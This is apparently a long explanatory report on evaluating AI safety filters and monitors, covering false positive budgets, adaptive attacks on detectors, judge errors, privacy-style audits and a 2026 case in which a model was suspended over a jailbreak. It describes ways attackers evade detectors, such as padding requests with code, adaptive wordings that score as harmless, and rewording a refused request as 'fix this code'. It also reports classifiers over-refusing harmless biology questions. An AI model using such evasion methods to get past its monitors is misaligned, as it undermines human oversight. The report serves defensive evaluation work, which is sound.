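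*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version, which uses a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a more expensive language model, which classifies them. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

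### Which harmless requests get blocked?

Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold using those weighted errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. With just the first two weights, the best threshold is where raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point would catch ten more percentage points of attacks. At that threshold, the example filter from the beginning, with a gap of 2, would have an FPR of 1.6% and catch 44% of attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, these weights make one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms. The paper publishes its weights, so readers who disagree with them can choose their own.

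The table shows some of the rates used to calculate the weighted error. The long attacks hide a harmful request in a large amount of code.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary coding requests | FPR, harmless security questions | FNR, short attacks | FNR, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
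| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Older type of probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |

The older probe's weighted error is only about 1.3 times the selected probe's, yet it misses 88% of the long attacks. An attacker who knew this would paste in a lot of code to get past it. False alarms also vary by type of user. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags 1 in 330 ordinary coding requests but 1 in 7 harmless questions from people who work on or study computer security. These people send few of the requests in live traffic, so their false alarms would barely change an average over it.

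### How many alarms can people check?

A filter acts on its own, but a monitor's alarms usually go to a person. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them include a harmful action, and the staff can review 100 alarms a day. Because harmful sessions are so rare, almost all alarms will be false, so the monitor's false positive rate can be at most about 0.1%. Its performance at 5% or 50% is irrelevant, since the staff couldn't review the resulting 5,000 or 50,000 alarms a day.

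The budget applies to sessions, but many monitors check every step within a session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that false alarms add up over these checks. If each check has an FPR of 5% and the errors are independent, a harmless session has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after 10 checks and a 64% chance after 20. To keep the rate at 0.1% per session with 200 checks in each, the monitor would need an FPR of about 0.0005% per check. In practice the errors are rarely independent, so the rate per session can be anywhere from the rate for one check to that rate times the number of checks. Evaluators can only determine it by counting how many harmless sessions have at least one false alarm.

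The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code. At one customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would produce that many blocked sessions if each session had 26 harmless actions.

People also check less carefully as the number of alarms grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who had to approve an agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Staff who only review alarms would probably do better than people busy programming, but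 they could tire in the same way. A lower FPR therefore saves work and may also make each review more reliable.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless commands it would have blocked in that experiment. The FPR is also missing for a test in which Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to giving the classifier more information about the code it protects, which could improve the curve. A stricter threshold could have produced the same drop, and only the FPR before and after the change would distinguish the two explanations.

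### Five ways to score the same two monitors

In the discussion of single numbers, detector A had the higher AUC, but detector B caught more attacks at low false positive rates. The table shows how both detectors score on several measures when the company with 100,000 sessions a day uses them as monitors.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Average TPR for FPRs up to 10% | 60% | 66% |
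| Average TPR for FPRs up to 1% | 26% | 54% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 14% | 49% |
| Precision when catching 50% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Precision when catching 80% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| False alarms per day when catching 50% | 2,275 | 135 |
| Harmful sessions caught per day with 100 alarms | 1.4 | 4.9 |

The second and third rows give the partial AUC, which averages the TPR only up to a chosen FPR limit. It ranks the monitors correctly for this company, but its value depends heavily on that limit, and even a limit of 1% is ten times the company's budget. The TPR at 0.1% FPR matches the budget exactly, but a company with more staff or less traffic would need the TPR at a different FPR.

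A precision–recall curve plots the share of alarms that are real (precision) against the share of attacks caught (recall, another name for the TPR). It shows how much of the reviewers' time is wasted on false alarms, and that A would be better for someone who had to catch 80% of attacks. But the curve changes with the base rate. If half the cases in a test set were harmful, A's precision when catching 50% of attacks would be 96% instead of 0.2%. A precision–recall curve from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to live traffic unless the evaluator recalculates it for a realistic base rate, which requires the ROC curve or the same information in another form.

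Alarms per day is the easiest figure for a manager to use, but it transfers poorly between companies because it depends on the traffic as well as the detector. A laboratory could publish the curve at low false positive rates, such as 0.01% to 1%, and each user could then calculate its own expected alarms per day from its traffic.

### High scores with few catches

Gao tested whether monitors with a good AUC stay useful when the false positive rate is capped. Each threshold had to keep that rate within the limit with 95% confidence, based on a separate set of harmless cases. In a test of whether a request was high-stakes, a monitor that combined a probe with features of the text had an AUC of 0.957. With a 5% limit, it caught 64% of the positive cases. Its false positive rate in the test was 0.7%, well below the limit, because the confidence requirement raised the threshold. In a second test,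 which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, the AUC was 0.935 and the monitor caught 72% of the positive cases.

In the third test, the monitor had to predict whether an agent that had just read a prompt injection would obey it. A probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at a budget of 5%, and four at 10%. This was partly because the AUC compared single attempts, while the budget applied to groups of ten attempts at the same task. The threshold therefore had to be high enough that even the highest-scoring harmless attempt in a group rarely set off an alarm. A system that makes one attempt per task would need a different threshold and could get quite different results.

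Developers can also train a monitor for the part of the curve that matters. In the refusal test, Gao trained a probe to maximize the partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. Its overall AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its TPR rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two probes by overall AUC would therefore have picked the one that performs worse at that budget. The same approach failed at a budget of 5%, where the TPR fell from 72% to 57%, and Gao presents the result as exploratory.

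Some researchers fix the TPR and report the FPR instead. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does this for probes that look for mistakes in language models' calls to software tools. To catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes had to flag on average about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. This format suits a user who can't tolerate many misses and can check alarms automatically, for example by having the model repeat the call. Human reviewers could not check a third of all calls, and readers can't tell from these figures what the probes would catch at an FPR of 0.1%.

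Benchmarks for guard models, which are language models trained to recognize unsafe text, often report the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so like precision it depends on the base rate. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers and reasoning traces, the notes that some models write before answering. A trace can contain dangerous instructions even if the model then refuses. For 14 of the 18 guard models, prompts were easiest to judge and traces hardest. WildGuard, one of the 14, had an F1 of 86% on prompts and 60% on traces.

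In this benchmark, 46% of the traces are unsafe. A guard that flagged every trace would have a precision of 46% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 63%, higher than that of six of the 18 models. The best model on traces has an F1 of 84%. If its precision and recall are both 84%, its false positive rate is about 14%. If only 1 in 10,000 traces were unsafe, about 1 in 1,600 of its alarms would be real.

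### An alarm at the wrong moment

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason and reports how many attacks a monitor catches at an FPR of at most 10%. It also measures when the alarm comes, and counts it as timely if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark has about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps, and in others a prompt injection tells the agent to do something harmful.

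The table shows four of the monitors, all based on the same small language model. The shares for caught and timely alarms each use the best threshold within the 10% limit.

| What the monitor judges | Split-up requests: AUC | Caught | Timely | Injections: AUC | Caught | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
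| Agent's latest action, read in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 100% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages picked out first | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 100% | 90% |

The second monitor has the highest AUC on split-up requests and the fewest timely alarms. It usually goes off too early, often at the user's message just before the agent commits to anything harmful. A reviewer who gets such an alarm may find nothing wrong yet and let the agent continue. Neither an ROC curve nor a tradeoff curve shows this problem, because both count an alarm at any point as a catch. An evaluator could count only timely alarms when drawing the curve, which would greatly lower it for every monitor on split-up requests.

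On injections, no threshold brought the same monitor's FPR below 63%. In the harmless cases in this part of the benchmark, the agent read the malicious instruction and ignored it. The same suspicious text therefore appears in both groups, and a monitor that scores the text can't separate them. Alarms on the harmless cases are false if the monitor is meant to stop agents from doing damage, but a security team looking for attackers would want to see them all.

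Pramod and colleagues examined this more closely with pairs of records that are identical until the agent either complies with a split-up request or refuses it. With most of the language models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusals, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 10%. Even a 10% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 alarms a day in the earlier example, far more than human reviewers could handle.

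## How far can a measured curve be trusted?

A measured curve for a jailbreak filter describes only the attackers that somebody tried, whereas the curve in a privacy proof limits what every possible attacker can achieve. The two curves can look identical, so readers may mistake a measurement for a guarantee. This is the main objection to borrowing the privacy view for safety evaluations.

Measurements also tend to make the defense look stronger than it is, because the attacks in a test set succeed at most as often as the best possible attacks would. The false positive rate (FPR) is easier to measure. People with harmless requests don't try to set off the filter, so a large random sample of their requests gives an accurate estimate.

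### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Reported attack success rates (ASRs) can be far lower than those a stronger attack achieves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with originally reported ASRs near zero. Evaluators had typically tested such defenses on fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, used plenty of computation, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defense, the ASR rose from 2% on a fixed list to 96% with the adapted attack. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

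Four of the 12 defenses were detectors. The automated attack, which had access to each detector's confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful attacks didn't look harmful, and Nasr and colleagues point out that the detectors couldn't have flagged them without many more false alarms. These attacks used wordings that score like harmless text, which lowers the true positive rate (TPR) at every usable false positive rate, so different thresholds wouldn't have solved the problem. A full ROC curve drawn from the old attacks would have been as misleading as a single number.

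A defender of curves can reply that a properly labeled curve at least shows the limits of the test. "Attack success rate: 1%" sounds like a property of the defense, but adding "against a fixed list of published attacks, one attempt each" makes clear that the test included nothing harder. Such labels would also make results from adaptive attacks clearer. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a well-equipped attacker and didn't study how hard each defense was to break, so their 90% figure doesn't distinguish a defense that takes an hour to break from one that takes a week, as an effort curve would.

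This reply seems right but incomplete, because a label doesn't show how much better the best untried attack would do. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defense robust. In a good evaluation, the evaluators try as hard as they can to break the defense and fail.

### How many trials does a low rate need?

Even with the attack held fixed, a finite test leaves uncertainty, and most of it is at the low rates that matter most. Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless requests. A filter with a false positive rate of p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

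p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Seeing no false alarms in 300 trials rules out only false alarm rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

A false alarm rate based on only a few false alarms is imprecise. Three in 3,000 trials is a measured rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Measuring the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 false alarms, which at a rate of 0.1% means 100,000 harmless requests. A company with a busy chatbot can easily collect that many. Attacks are scarcer, so the miss rate is often harder to measure precisely.

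Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with warning systems for drivers and robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. A system that catches all 30 dangerous situations in a test may still miss up to 9.5% of such situations in the long run. Proving a miss rate below 5% would take 59 situations without a miss.

Engineers can use fewer cases if they accept a weaker guarantee. For example, they might record 19 dangerous situations and set the alarm threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. If the next dangerous situation is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that all orderings of the 20 are equally likely, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest. The system therefore misses it with a probability of at most 5%. But this probability is an average over all the sets of 19 that the engineers might have recorded. A threshold based on one particular set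 has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of dangerous situations in the long run. With 59 recorded situations, that chance falls to just under 5%.

The guarantee also allows failures to cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. An AI company resembles the fleet owner, because users can share a jailbreak that works. Attackers also break the exchangeability assumption when they design new attacks to get past the threshold. The method is more reliable for limiting false alarms on harmless traffic, as long as that traffic doesn't change much.

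### Is 2 in 226,000 better than 13 in 695,000?

The table adds 95% ranges to the vulnerability rates that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's filters. The ranges assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
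| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four ranges overlap. Overlap alone doesn't show that two rates are equal, but comparing the rates directly is no more conclusive. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in the first two rows, so if both systems were equally vulnerable, it would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The production system's almost fourfold lead over the oldest design would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

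The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all the designs were equally vulnerable, a gap this large from the oldest design would appear by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This is some evidence that reading the request and the answer together, as all three newer systems do, helps, although pooling results after seeing them risks mistaking noise for a pattern. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference like the one between the first two rows, attackers would need to send about two million queries to each system.

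The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these counts are only roughly Poisson. Queries aren't independent attempts. The four attacks that got answers to every question on the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to develop, so thousands of queries may belong to a single search. One skilled person may also find several related weaknesses. Such clustering makes counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

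The rate wasn't constant either. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the attackers practice questions with grading criteria, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question while cutting those for narrower attacks. Even the number of queries depends partly on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those using the free access for something else, so the count would also miss an attacker skilled enough to avoid refusals.

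A curve's uncertainty interval doesn't account for attackers who weren't in the test. The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

### When the judge is wrong

Jailbreak tests have another source of error, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let a be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR now stand for the judge's own rates, meaning the shares of real successes and real failures that it counts as successes. The expected result is

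ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Half of the attacks on each succeed (a = 0.5), and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured ASR is 0.60. On the second, it recognizes 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, so the measured ASR is 0.46. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

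Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. Judges may also overstate the success of some attacks. Attacks that add strings of odd characters can cause a model to produce rambling text, which judges sometimes count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

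An evaluator who knows those rates can correct for them:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the example. The correction becomes fragile when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, the measured ASR is about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the apparent successes are false. To show that the judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to check 3,000 failed attacks by hand and find no mistakes.

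Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its answers as successes, the measured ASR is 1% after one attempt and, if the errors are independent, 63% after 100. An automated attack that keeps whatever the judge scores highest also selects for the judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automated judges as they fool other models, and they checked all their own attacks by hand.

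### Auditing a privacy claim

Privacy researchers audit a guarantee by comparing the ε from the proof with the lower limit on ε from an attack. If the lower limit exceeds the proof's ε, either the proof or the program is wrong.

A classic audit picks two datasets that differ in one record and trains on each of them hundreds or thousands of times, which is impractical for large models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to do it with a single run:

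1. Choose many training examples, called canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary for signs that the model trained on it. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If the algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. The guesses aren't independent, because all the canaries went into the same model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching any given number of correct guesses is no higher than if they were independent and each had this maximum probability. (A small δ adds a small correction.) If 90 of 100 guesses are right, then with 95% confidence the probability of a correct guess is at least 83.6%, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164),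 or 1.6, and a claim of ε = 1 is false. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5, at the same confidence.

They tested this on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. Where the proof gave ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The auditor could watch every training step and insert artificial canaries designed to be easy to detect. (Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which, as they acknowledge, makes the true confidence somewhat lower than 95%.)

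Part of the remaining gap comes from describing the guarantee by a single (ε, δ) pair. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (*Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, 2025) instead test a whole claimed tradeoff curve. They calculate how many correct guesses the curve allows and reject the curve if the auditor makes more. The table compares the two methods for Gaussian noise, using a simulated attacker who guesses as well as possible. All values are ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

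| Noise level σ | True value | Audit with one pair | Audit with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.99 | 4.99 | 8.16 |
| 1 | 4.37 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Testing many pairs from the same curve one by one hardly improved on testing a single pair. The gain comes from using the entire curve at once, so curves help check a guarantee as well as state it. But the auditor must assume a family of curves, such as the Gaussian ones, to turn the result into an ε. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also start from f-DP and report lower limits close to the true values for several algorithms. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that a related method caught a bug in implementations of private algorithms.

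A single run can miss some leaks. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes three algorithms that have no finite ε but on which even the best auditor does little better than guessing at random. One publishes a single random record, so the auditor learns nothing about the others. Another usually publishes nothing but very occasionally publishes everything, so a single run will probably miss the leak. The third publishes only whether the number of "yes" answers in the data is odd or even. An attacker who knew all the answers but one could work out the last, but the auditor has randomized them all and doesn't know the rest. Unlike the definition of differential privacy, a one-run audit covers only average records, typical outputs and attackers who know little about the rest of the data.

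More runs can overcome some of these limits but take more computation. Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, run an algorithm many times and estimate its entire tradeoff curve without knowing how it works. They then find the point where the estimate falls furthest below the claimed curve and draw a box around it that contains the true point with 95% confidence. The auditor reports a violation only if the whole box lies below the claimed curve.

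In one test, the claimed μ was 0.5 but the true μ was 1, which allows an attacker twice the TPR at a 5% FPR. The auditor missed this false claim with a million samples and caught it with ten million. A subtler false claim about DP-SGD took 100 million samples to catch. These were toy problems with ten records, where each sample took a tiny fraction of a second. The box is wide mostly because it allows for the possibility that the auditor's classifier isn't the best one. If it covered only sampling error, it would be less than a twentieth as wide.

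### What would a safety audit need?

A comparable audit of AI safety would start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose a company says that its monitor catches at least 90% of a certain kind of harmful action by AI agents, with false alarms in at most 0.1% of ordinary sessions. The auditor could prepare pairs of sessions that are identical except that one includes the harmful action, then flip a coin to decide which session in each pair to show the monitor. The auditor would already know whether each session included the harmful action, so the audit would not need a judge to decide whether the monitor was right.

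If the monitor misses 20 of 100 harmful sessions, the claim that it catches 90% is almost certainly false, because a monitor that did would miss 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time. Checking the limit on false alarms would take at least 3,000 ordinary sessions, sampled separately because the harmless halves of the pairs may not resemble normal traffic.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) calls random assignment by coin flip the key statistical assumption behind ordinary privacy audits, though it proposes a way to do without it. Safety benchmarks often take their attacks from one source and their harmless cases from another, so a detector can score well by recognizing the source, for example from the style of the people who wrote the attacks.

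The auditor would also need the kind of access that privacy auditors have. Steinke and colleagues could see every step of training and choose canaries close to the worst case. To audit a monitor, the auditor would need to know how it works, see its scores and have time to design attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues similarly recommend telling human attackers the details of every defense in the system.

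Even with all this, the audit would limit the answer from one side only. For the image classifier, the proven ε of 4 supplies the other limit, so the true value lies between 1.8 and 4. A monitor has no such proof, so the auditor can say that its catch rate against the best attack is no higher than the lowest rate measured so far, give or take sampling error, but not how much lower it could be.

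## How do decision-makers use these numbers?

A company that has measured a detector's curve still has to pick a threshold, and a government that reads the results may have to decide whether a model stays on the market. Both decisions depend on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the error rates.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Let c_M be the cost of a missed attack and c_F the cost of a false alarm. With π for the base rate, the average cost per request is

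cost = π · c_M · FNR + (1 − π) · c_F · FPR.

Lowering the threshold a little catches more attacks and adds false alarms. This pays as long as the extra catches save more than the extra false alarms cost. At the best threshold the two are equal, so the ROC curve has the slope

(1 − π) · c_F / (π · c_M).

The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio there. The rule is therefore the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, except that costs and the base rate now determine the cut-off k. For the example filter, with scores N(0,1) for harmless requests and N(2,1) for attacks, the ratio is e^(2x − 2), and the best threshold is

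x = 1 + ½ · ln((1 − π) · c_F / (π · c_M)).

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is an attack. The best threshold is 1.0 for a user for whom a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2.96 for a user for whom it is only 20 times as bad. The table shows each user's expected losses over 100,000 requests, with each miss counted as the equivalent number of false alarms.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
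|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2.96 | 0.16% | 17% | 83,200 | 1,800 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 63,800 | 2,300 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 31,700 | 16,200 |

The first user's best threshold would cost the second user eight times as much as having no filter. The popular 1% false positive rate costs the first user twice as much as their best threshold, and the second user would do better to switch the filter off. A data sheet with one operating point can't help both, but the whole curve would let any user find the best threshold for their own situation.

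Attackers can also change which threshold is best. If they reword their requests so that the gap between the means shrinks from 2 to 1, the first user should lower the threshold to 0.5 and accept a false positive rate of 31%. The second should raise it to 4.4, where the filter almost never flags a request.

Estimating c_M is the hard part, because a missed attack may give the attacker nothing new or a working weapon.

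### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had to judge a model's safeguards with most of these quantities unknown. On June 9, Anthropic had released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious. A low threshold is easier to justify with this design because a weaker answer is less of a loss to harmless users than a refusal.

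False alarms still affected some users more than others. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged API request was refused outright unless the developer had switched on the fallback.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that an automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation after each block, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Outside participants made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. The UK AI Security Institute did better, finding a jailbreak within hours that worked on single questions. About two days later, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack out of the model.

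Shortly after the launch, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

On June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, PBS reported. The same day, the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

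Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm and read the researchers' paper. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. It refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argued that nobody could block this without making the model worse for defenders, who need such repairs and tests. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

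The government lifted the controls on June 30. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

The 99% applies only to one known technique and has little to do with what the two sides disagreed about. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the paper's one exploit demonstration. If that is right, a miss of this kind gives an attacker almost nothing, and c_M is close to zero however often the technique works. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, though Moussouris reached a similar one. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether the government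 had other evidence.

By September, Anthropic had relaxed part of the restriction. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, the model will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but still refuses to search compiled programs, a technique more often used by attackers. Any user can therefore get much of what the researchers needed a trick to get in June, though not the exploit.

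### Which error rates were public?

The table lists what Anthropic had published about each kind of error at each step.

| Date (2026) | Event | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | 5% of short hacking tasks completed; two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts | Classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions; 0.01% to 0.49% refused in a test |
| June 12 | Suspension | No new rate | No new rate |
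| June 30 | New classifier | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases | "More often" flagged |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | No rate | Biology fallbacks down by about 85% |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 100% of harmful test examples flagged | Charts of block rates for defensive work |
| October 16 | New monitoring method | 78% caught | 1% false positive rate |

The launch figure of "under 5% of sessions" is a trigger rate, which includes both real attacks and false alarms and depends on what users ask. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own benchmark of economically useful tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of them.

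A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 in Claude Code. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5 answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the classifier blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked fewer of the virology questions, 11 of 15. The 36% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic because the testers chose half the subjects for being close to biology, chemistry or medicine. For a biology teacher, the relevant rate was close to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% upward.

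Anthropic's own test of harmless requests found refusal rates of 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on its website. The test covered sensitive topics from the company's usage policy, such as violence. The switch to Opus 4.8 was active during the test, so a biology question that Opus 4.8 answered would probably not have counted as a refusal. Both tests could be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a very wrong idea of the other's results.

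Anthropic explained its caution with the idea of a "safety margin". It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5 it made this margin much wider than before, which means a lower threshold on the curve. The company's diagrams show the threshold moving but have no numbers, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the classifiers block for each attack they prevent.

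The same gap makes the August change hard to judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%, and attributes this to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones. That would improve the tradeoff curve. But Anthropic also moved the boundary toward allowing more, and says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests, so part of the drop may come from a higher threshold. Because the 85% figure is relative, a teacher also can't use it to work out how often the classifier will interrupt a lesson.

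In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave a full operating point for a different tool, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it answers. At a 1% false positive rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of the flags are correct. The rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that neither detects doesn't count as a miss. A company that could review only a tenth as many flags would need the catch rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, which would be about 50% if the scores for harmful and harmless conversations followed two bell curves of equal width.

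Figures from other laboratories have similar gaps. The rates quoted earlier for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Meta's safeguards cover only attacks. Research papers have been more informative than system cards. Google's paper on its Gemini probes and Anthropic's paper on its four filter designs both cover ordinary requests as well as attacks. But each company used its own attacks and ordinary requests, so a buyer can't use these papers to rank the companies' safeguards.

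According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than the public Fable. Attackers should be rarer among verified applicants, and a false alarm does more harm to a vaccine researcher than to a casual user. Both differences raise the best threshold, so a looser filter can be right for this group even with the same detector and attacks.

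### A severity scale for jailbreaks

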